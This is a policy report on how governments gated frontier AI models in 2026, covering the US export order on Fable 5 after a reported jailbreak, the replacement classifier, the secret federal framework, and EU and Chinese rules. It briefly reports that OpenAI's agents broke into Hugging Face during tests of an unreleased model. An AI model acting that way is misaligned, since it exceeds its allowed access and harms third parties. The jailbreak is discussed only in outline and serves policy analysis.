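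The government's technical staff seem to have been less worried. After the head of the Commerce Department barred foreigners from the model, researchers at the department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after the dispute. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had also worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

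Anthropic's broader objection was that if every frontier developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt. The prediction is reasonable, because nobody has yet built a model that resists every such attack. But the administration seems to have asked only that Anthropic fix a reported flaw or withdraw the model. A rule like that need not stop all releases if someone can quickly decide which reports are serious.

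Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. The disagreement was therefore more about how the government had used this power than whether it should have it.

### A scale for judging a bypass

No agreed standard existed for deciding how serious a bypass was, so Anthropic began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a bypass on four questions:

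- How much does it add to existing tools, including weaker models?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

Amazon's finding would score close to zero on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. It would probably score low on the second, because Anthropic calls the technique narrow. Anthropic has published little evidence on the other two. A scale like this would have given both sides specific points to argue about in June, but Anthropic helped write it, and it puts Anthropic's main defence first.

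For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it launched a programme for security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### The terms of the return

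Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In rare cases, the model may still provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

That figure covers only one technique and may not apply to others. Even a 1% miss rate can matter against an automated attacker. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic stores 30 days of traffic, which gives it a chance to notice someone who keeps trying.

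The tradeoff was more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Anthropic regarded the behaviour in Amazon's report as a borderline case within Fable 5's safety margin.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 matched what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers, so the customer may get much the same help. The classifier therefore probably removed very little danger for the specific tasks in Amazon's report. It may still have closed a loophole that someone could have exploited further, and it gave the government a concrete fix.

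Anthropic also made commitments about its future dealings with the government:

- Government partners will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work beside them.
- Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response. It will also send officials its threat reports before publication.
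- Anthropic will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It gave no amount.
- Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

It is not certain that any of these were conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic presents them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Wingrove and Metz wrote on 27 June that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the government, but their unnamed sources said US officials had told the company that the restrictions would end once it had addressed their security concerns. Commerce lifted the controls four days after the first partial exemption, and Anthropic announced the new classifier the same day, a sequence that strongly suggests an exchange.

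The suspension denied every customer all use of Fable 5 for 19 days. The classifier that replaced it affects only people whose work resembles the blocked behaviour, but it has no end date.

Suppose a software team sends 100 requests a day, and the suspension moved 1,900 of its requests to a weaker model. If the stricter classifier wrongly diverts two extra requests a day, it will take 950 days, more than two and a half years, to divert as many. For a security team that has 40 extra requests diverted each day, it will take less than seven weeks. The classifier was therefore less disruptive than the suspension for most customers, but security professionals may have ended up worse off than under a short suspension. These numbers are invented because Anthropic has not published the real rate of wrongly diverted requests.

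### Whether export law covers a hosted model

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS can do this when it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

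Both provisions depend on the model being something the export rules cover, which means a commodity, software or technology. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, such as the drawings for building an engine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify the other item. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to AI models of this kind.

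Commerce might answer that the other item is hacking software. It would then have to show that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary for making such software. Anthropic's finding that eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration would weaken that argument for Fable 5. The government would have a stronger case with Mythos 5, because it turns known flaws into working exploits far more often than Opus 4.8 does.

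The provisions also apply only if there is an export, a re-export or a transfer. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on these opinions, which remain on the BIS website. BIS can change its interpretation, but its published advice supported the way Anthropic was already serving foreign customers.

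A further difficulty is that Section 744.22(b) is about particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. The order left Americans free to use the model, which weakens one argument Commerce could make for a worldwide bar, that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as a Canadian online. The officer could pose as an American just as easily. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person.

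Legal commentators disagree about how new the order was. Just Security thinks only its reach was unprecedented. Mayer Brown thinks it was also new for Commerce to treat a model as a controlled item and access to it as an export. Mayer Brown's view is more persuasive, because the earlier letters on chips and chip-making equipment covered goods that plainly fell under export law.

The answer matters to other companies too. On a broad reading, any American firm that lets foreigners use an AI product over the internet, or employs foreign engineers to maintain one, might need a licence. On a narrow reading, Commerce was concerned only with models that can mount cyberattacks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could clarify this by publishing a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. Developers would then know in advance which technical features would bring a model under the rules.

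### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that builds tools for litigation lawyers, brought a case that might have tested the order. The company is based in the United States but has Canadian software developers who work from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and named Lutnick among the defendants.

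MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the government's powers under three laws: the Export Control Reform Act; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions in a declared emergency; and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the order while the case continued.

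Legion's Canadian developers made it a useful plaintiff because they would have lost Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to check everyone's nationality. If Legion had employed only Americans, the government could have argued that its loss came from Anthropic's decision to shut down completely.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". It argued that AI develops so quickly that a company cannot catch up after losing access to a model. This is a claim about iteration speed, but Legion had to show irreparable harm to win an injunction. Fable 5 had been available for three days, and Legion still had Opus 4.8. Losing Fable 5 may well have slowed Legion's developers, but the claim that it threatened the company's survival is harder to believe.

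The court never ruled on any of this. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the order's withdrawal, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that companies building on American AI still faced the threat of arbitrary disruption. She was not a neutral observer, but the legal question did remain open, and Commerce could send another such letter.

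Anthropic, the company under the order, had the most direct grounds to challenge it but chose to negotiate. While Legion's suit was pending, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration" for working towards a quick resolution. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing only weeks earlier, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have endangered those plans. A developer in that position has good reason to settle even if it expects to win in court, so Commerce's theory could go untested for a long time.

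### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a bill, the *Remote Access Security Act*, that would settle part of the question by adding remote access to the activities Commerce can control under the 2018 act, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

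A developer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 on an American server would fit most of that definition. So would a foreign employee in San Francisco, if the server is elsewhere. The bill would give Commerce a much firmer basis for licensing such use. But the definition applies only to an "item" under US export jurisdiction, so Commerce would still have to show that a hosted model is one.

The bill would also require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules, including the security risk and the possible effect on the US economy. Commerce would not need their approval.

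The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, and it had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

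Both law firms see the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power today. An unpassed bill is weak evidence on its own, since legislators sometimes want to confirm a power that an agency already has. BIS's push for the bill is stronger evidence, because the agency apparently thought it needed a change in the law. The June order came five months after the House vote, and Commerce acted as though it already had the power.

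### The November rule on chips and servers

Commerce did regulate remote access in a published rule, but that rule covered access to computing power. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November as a way to stop companies from evading chip controls through data centres in third countries. US rules had prevented Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American AI chips. Those companies could apparently still rent time on such chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

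Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that will supply companies from listed countries with computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across all the chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low.

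| | June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | November rule on chips and servers |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Use of two finished models | Large amounts of rented computing power |
| Who loses access | Every foreign national, anywhere | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 listed countries, including China and Russia |
| Who needs a licence | Anthropic | Exporters of the hardware and anyone who later holds it, including data centre operators |
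| Smallest use covered | A single request | More than 12 million units of processing performance |
| How Commerce issued it | A private letter with immediate effect | A published rule with 60 days for public comment after it takes effect |

The rule mainly restricts what foreign companies can build and run, so it affects a Chinese developer much like a development limit. Moonshot AI feared that losing this kind of overseas computing power would slow its releases. Data centres that serve only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

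The rule could still cover access to models indirectly. WilmerHale reads it as also covering some cases in which a data centre rents chips to a permitted customer that then trains or provides AI models for a company from a listed country. Exporters will therefore have to find out about their customers' customers.

In one respect, BIS has a stronger legal basis here than it had in June, because export law plainly covers physical goods such as chips and servers. But it had previously advised that renting out computing capacity falls outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It now treats a data centre's switch to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs permission, even if the chips never move. It also claims that a rule from October 2023 already barred some of this renting. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear statutory authority for every part of the new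 rule.

The BIS rule takes effect on 19 November, its scheduled publication date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that already supplies significant computing power to the listed companies then has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so.

The rule also formally repeals the January 2025 framework on model weights. The administration had decided in May 2025 not to enforce the framework, but its text had remained in the regulations.

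## How do governments gate a model before its release?

The Commerce Department cut off access to Fable 5 three days after its release. A government can also act before release, when no customers depend on the model and the developer can still change it. In the United States, officials ask developers for early access and sometimes for a limited first release. China requires a security assessment and a filing before a service opens to the public. In the European Union, developers don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw it.

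### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires several agencies to set up two things by 1 August: a classified test to identify models of concern, and a voluntary procedure for developers to show those models to the government.

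The test covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model with a worrying command of biology but ordinary hacking skills would fall outside it. The agencies set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a particular model has reached it, after consulting other officials.

Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can:

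- ask whether a model it is still developing is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not to the public, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out. If Larch finishes a model on 1 March and gives the government access that day, partners could have it on 31 March. The public would get it when the partner stage ended, and the order sets no limit on that stage, so the total wait could be much longer than 30 days.

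A draft that Trump abandoned in May set the government's access window at 90 days, and an earlier unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Mondaq's legal analysis, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, describes the final length as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

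Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. But this clause applies only to section 3, and another provision preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that felt forced to take part could not sue for breach of section 3(c). It could only challenge whatever other power officials had used against it, as Legion LegalTech tried to do.

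Before Trump's executive order, the US government already tested unreleased models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order added a secret threshold, put an intelligence agency in charge of it, and let officials help choose the first users.

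### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework was private but not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials presented the final version to these companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

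Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have worked largely from memory. Everything publicly known about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

On their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents national security risks. Closed-source means the developer does not release the weights. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an August report on the briefings, found no clear definition of the other two terms. A month later, one source said officials were in effect telling companies that they would know when they were making a frontier model. The classified benchmark may set a precise cutoff, but a developer would have to ask the government where its model stands. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that secret criteria deny companies and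 the public the chance to comment that they usually have when a federal agency sets a standard.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A launch-ready model gives testers a better idea of what customers will receive, including the safeguards. But submitting later also makes the review more likely to delay the launch. If Larch could submit an early version five weeks before finishing its work, a 30-day review would end before the launch date, but if it had to submit the finished model, the review could delay the launch by the full 30 days.

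Several administration officials carry out the review, not a single office. In September, Axios' sources still did not know clearly who those officials were or how a company should approach them. The process is even harder for smaller developers, because firms that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

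The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This is backwards on technical grounds, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. The exclusion makes more sense as a concession to the limits of a voluntary scheme. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. American developers of open models avoid the review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. In early August, the administration was already considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

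### Whether the window locks out the developer's own staff

Under one reported term, the review could limit internal deployment. Axios wrote in August that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models", and that the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some access to the model while the US government evaluates it.

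The sentence could also be referring to government employees. The order requires protections against "insider risk" when a developer hands a model over, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would spell out those protections in the framework. Limiting and logging federal testers' use of the model would help protect against that risk. Developers would also have little reason to volunteer if it meant going a month without their best model, but the companies at the August meeting agreed to the terms.

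The two readings have very different effects on a developer's speed. If the limit applies to federal testers, Larch's engineers can use the new model throughout March to build the next one, but if it applies to Larch's staff, they have to work with the old model that month. No published text confirms either reading.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

Before the government had a framework for gating models, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partially returned, OpenAI opened a preview to selected partners only and shared their names with the government. It released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later.

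OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of arrangement becoming the long-term default. In a paper published on 2 June, the day of the executive order, it had already called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder pointed out that such a rule would also benefit large, well-funded companies commercially, because smaller rivals would find it harder to meet. OpenAI's two positions are consistent, since a statutory test would apply to its competitors too and OpenAI could plan for it, whereas a request in the last days before a launch offers neither advantage.

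The request caused a delay of at most 13 days. OpenAI might have begun with a preview anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, and used the time to fix faults. The handover of names also doesn't show what officials did with them. They may strike names from the list, check it for companies of concern, or simply file it.

### Who chooses the first users

CNBC's two unnamed sources and the White House official who contradicted them in July could both have been right. The sources said the White House controlled which companies used the newest models, while the official denied that it approved releases. The June order provides for officials to help select trusted partners. If OpenAI can launch whenever it likes but officials can remove a bank from the preview, the government controls who gets early access without approving the launch.

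The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. The worry has some basis, since the Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute. The chosen companies can use the most capable models before their competitors, and Ropes & Gray expects this could create a tiered market.

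Allied governments don't know whether they will get access either. Axios reported that it was unclear in August whether any of them could qualify as a trusted partner. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as unsettled.

### When a request is still voluntary

A request is plainly voluntary if a company that refuses it loses only the benefit on offer, but a company that refuses to join the framework may lose somewhat more. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but they warn that a company that does so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity help or becoming a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray expects a widely adopted voluntary scheme to become a standard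 that everyone has to meet. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Those are ordinary pressures for any supplier to a large customer. The export order of 12 June added a more serious one, the risk of a sudden suspension.

A rough calculation shows how much this could influence a company that received a request two weeks later. OpenAI lost at most 13 days of public sales by waiting, while the Fable 5 suspension lasted 19 days. If a company counted only lost days and expected another 19-day suspension, waiting would be the better choice only if refusing carried more than a 68% chance of suspension (13 divided by 19). But in late June nobody knew how long the Fable 5 suspension would last. If the company feared a 130-day suspension, waiting would be the better choice at any chance above 10%. The company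 would also have to consider its foreign staff, because the June suspension cut off foreign staff as well as customers.

A threat can change a company's decision even if it is unstated and unlikely to be carried out. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but complying was only partly voluntary in practice. The evidence for coercion is stronger in Anthropic's case, if David Sacks's account of a refused request is accurate. In OpenAI's case, the pressure is inferred from the timing.

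Conner and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute both call the American system "de facto" licensing. Developers do face pressure to comply, but the system is less orderly than the term suggests. A company that applies for a real licence can usually read the criteria, knows when to expect an answer and can appeal a refusal. American developers have no criteria to read, no date for an answer and no way to appeal. But they can lawfully release a model without asking, which is a real freedom if officials leave them alone afterwards. Commerce could make its requests more clearly voluntary by publishing the grounds on which it would use export controls and stating that refusing a review is not one of them.

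### From the September accord to December

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

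- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who does the same from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord is broader than the June order, which covers only pre-release tests of cyber ability. But it contains no waiting period and gives officials no say over a launch. The companies hire their own auditors, and the accord prescribes no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. It also creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

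In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it began with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents. The August framework had no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by unreleased models. That gap became hard to ignore after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of an unreleased model.

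By early December the companies had discussed the next steps with the government. According to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), they promised to set up the internal teams and hire the external auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have complied.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI (now renamed CAISSI to match the president's vocabulary), has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this will bias the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth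 of that of Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute also tests models before release on a voluntary basis, but Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American centre's.

Because the threshold is secret, the framework is private and no test results have been published, outsiders cannot establish what officials asked for before the later releases, whether from OpenAI and Anthropic in September or from Google for its own models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, was the company's first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk on its own scale. A government test of cyber ability would have little purpose if it did not cover such a model. Anthropic had already promised the government early access to its frontier models.

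### State laws require disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have moved ahead of Congress with laws that define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. Latham & Watkins puts all three thresholds at more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. A developer can tell from its own records whether a model qualifies, which it cannot do with a classified threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The report must describe how much outside evaluators were involved, but the developer does not have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also mainly requires disclosure. Neither law requires a developer to get the state's permission before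 releasing a model. A developer that fails to disclose risks a penalty, but its model stays on the market.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act also lets a developer release a general-purpose model without permission, though it imposes more duties. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, the law presumes the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A Larch model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would trigger these duties in Europe but fall below California's threshold.

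The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk could lead to a capability restriction, such as a stricter classifier, and a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model is a deployment limit. The Commission's requests carry more legal weight than the White House's, because a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

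The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate the model. The office can ask for access through an API or for the source code, and can appoint independent experts to help. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a danger. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if such an evaluation has given it serious and well-supported grounds for concern. The article does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would still be unwise to seek a withdrawal on weaker evidence, since EU courts require its measures to be proportionate.

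The act sets no deadline for the whole process. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers there. Developers normally have at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. A developer can challenge a measure in the EU's General Court within two months, but the measure stays in force unless the court grants interim relief.

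### China

China's gate applies to services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators have applied this requirement broadly to public chatbots. A company that develops a model and uses it only in-house is exempt, so its engineers can use a new model before the public can. If Nolan's reading of the American framework is right, China restricts in-house use less than the United States does.

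The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, decides whether a model can be released. Its provincial office examines the application first and passes it to the national office. The provider submits its own assessment, which covers its training data and test results, and regulators can try out the service.

The country's cybersecurity standards committee says a provider should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model should decline at least 95% of the questions in a set it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% in a set it ought to answer. The committee lists political content first among the dangers, ahead of discrimination, commercial offences and violations of privacy. These tests therefore mainly measure the answers users will see, while the NSA's benchmark measures how well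 a model can hack.

The measures set no deadline for the security assessment. A related rule gives the regulator 30 working days to process an algorithm filing once the papers are complete, but the whole process usually takes months. There is no special appeal, so a provider would have to ask for reconsideration within 60 days or sue within six months under general administrative law.

### The procedures compared

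| | United States (June order and framework) | European Union (AI Act, Article 93) | China (2023 measures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed before release | No | No | In effect yes, for public services that meet the test |
| Who decides | The NSA director designates models; several officials review them | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration, provincial office first |
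| Evidence | Classified cyber benchmark and direct access to the model | Documents, the Commission's own evaluation, expert alerts | The provider's assessment, test questions and regulators' checks |
| Time | Up to 30 days, then a partner stage with no set limit | No overall deadline; normally at least ten working days to respond | No overall deadline; usually months |
| If the developer refuses | No penalty in the order; officials may turn to other laws | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | It may not offer the service to the public |
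| Appeal | None under the order | EU General Court | Reconsideration or a lawsuit under general law |

These procedures leave developers uncertain about different things when they plan a launch. Suppose Larch wants to release a model in China, Europe and the United States on 31 March. In China, it would have to apply months ahead and could not promise customers that date. In Europe, it could launch on that date but would have to keep enough evidence of its testing to defend the model if the Commission later opened an inquiry. In the United States, it would first have to ask the NSA whether the model was covered. If it was, Larch could offer access on 1 March and still not know how long officials would want the partner stage to last. Larch could lawfully end that stage at any time, but without a published rule, it could not be sure whether Commerce would respond with an export order.

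## Can a government limit how much a model is used?

A government can cap the use of a hosted model, because the host already counts every token for billing and can refuse requests above a limit. AI companies already limit their own customers this way. The US measures of 2026 determined who could use a model and when, but let the company decide how much. Most current proposals for usage limits concern a developer's use of its own models and computing power for AI research.

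### How a provider caps use

Providers commonly limit each customer's requests per minute and tokens per minute. Together, the two limits stop programs that send thousands of tiny messages or a few enormous ones. A customer who exceeds either limit gets an error and has to try again later.

Real use comes in bursts, which a flat per-minute cap handles badly. A programmer may send nothing for ten minutes and then ask for a review of 200 files. Many online services therefore use a method called a token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to b tokens and refills at a steady rate of r tokens a minute. Every request takes out as many tokens as it uses, and an account with an empty bucket has to wait for the refill. (In computer networks, where engineers first used the method, a token is a permit to send some data. For a language model, one permit can cover one token of text.)

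The method limits an account's total use over T minutes to b + rT. The account can use only what was in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, and what was added during those minutes, which is at most rT.

Suppose Larch gives each account a bucket of 2 million tokens that refills at 0.5 million a minute. An account can then use at most 2 + (0.5 × 60) = 32 million tokens in an hour. It can use 2.5 million in one minute, which is five times the refill rate. Over a day it can use 722 million, and the bucket's size hardly matters. A rule against sudden bursts should therefore restrict the bucket's size, b, and a rule against sustained heavy use should restrict the refill rate, r.

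### Whose use the cap counts

A customer who opens 100 accounts with Larch can use 3.2 billion tokens an hour without breaking any account's limit. A government rule must therefore specify whether its limit applies to each user, each organisation or the whole service.

A cap on each user is the easiest kind to run, but people can get around it by opening more accounts, which usually takes little more than an email address. It also barely limits total use. If all 2 million of Larch's customers used their full allowance, they would consume 64 trillion tokens in an hour.

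To cap each organisation's use, Larch would have to know which accounts belong together, including those of subsidiaries, contractors and staff who reach the model through another company's cloud service. A cap on the whole service avoids that problem and limits total use, but someone must then decide who gets the tokens. Larch would probably raise its prices or favour its largest customers, and an advertising firm's agents might use up the hour's supply, leaving none for a hospital.

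A token quota also limits the amount of text a model processes, not the amount of work it does. If Larch's next model solves the same problems with half as many tokens, an unchanged quota allows twice as much work.

Companies already set different caps for different models. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Zvi reprints, calculated that a $200-a-month Claude plan allows up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 use at API prices, but only $2,460 worth of Claude Fable 5.2 use. A government could likewise cap only the most capable model.

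### Whether any government has set a quota

The main government measures of 2026 do not appear to include a quota on model use. The June export order, the partner lists that followed it, and the published terms of the EU's AI Act and China's filing rules set no ceiling on tokens or requests. Anthropic, not a government, capped subscribers' use when Fable 5 returned in July. A government quota may still exist somewhere, since the White House framework is unpublished and a smaller measure could easily go unnoticed. The European Commission's power to make a developer "restrict" a model might also allow it to require a cap on use.

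The nearest exception is the November rule on chips, which is based on how much computing power a foreign company can rent, not how much anyone uses a model.

Keep the Future Human, an essay on how to avoid building superintelligence, proposes something closer to a true rate limit. It calls for a technical control that would cap how fast a model runs, and for global limits on the computing power used for training and inference (running a finished model). The speed control would not be enough on its own, because an operator could make up for halved speed by running twice as many copies.

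An American quota would also need a legal basis. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting API access would be a prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech before it happens. They also argue that an agency would need authority from Congress. A quota that applies regardless of what people ask about might be easier to defend than a ban on certain subjects, but it would still block some speech in advance.

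### From customers to the developer's own research

A quota on customer use does not limit internal deployment, and it could help a developer's research by freeing chips. Suppose Larch has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them to serve customers. If a quota halves customer use, Larch can use 30,000 more chips for experiments. A government that wants to slow the development of more capable models therefore has to limit what the developer does with its own models and chips.

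In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but their letter did not specify how. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or in the whole world, reach a given level of capability. The group spent "the better part of a week" on the post and calls its proposals tentative.

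It sets out four options: a pause, minimum shares of computing power for certain uses, an age limit on the models that do AI research, and a cap on risk. It proposes starting with whichever option takes the least preparation, and using either the minimum shares or the age limit, not both.

### Rules on how a company divides its computing power

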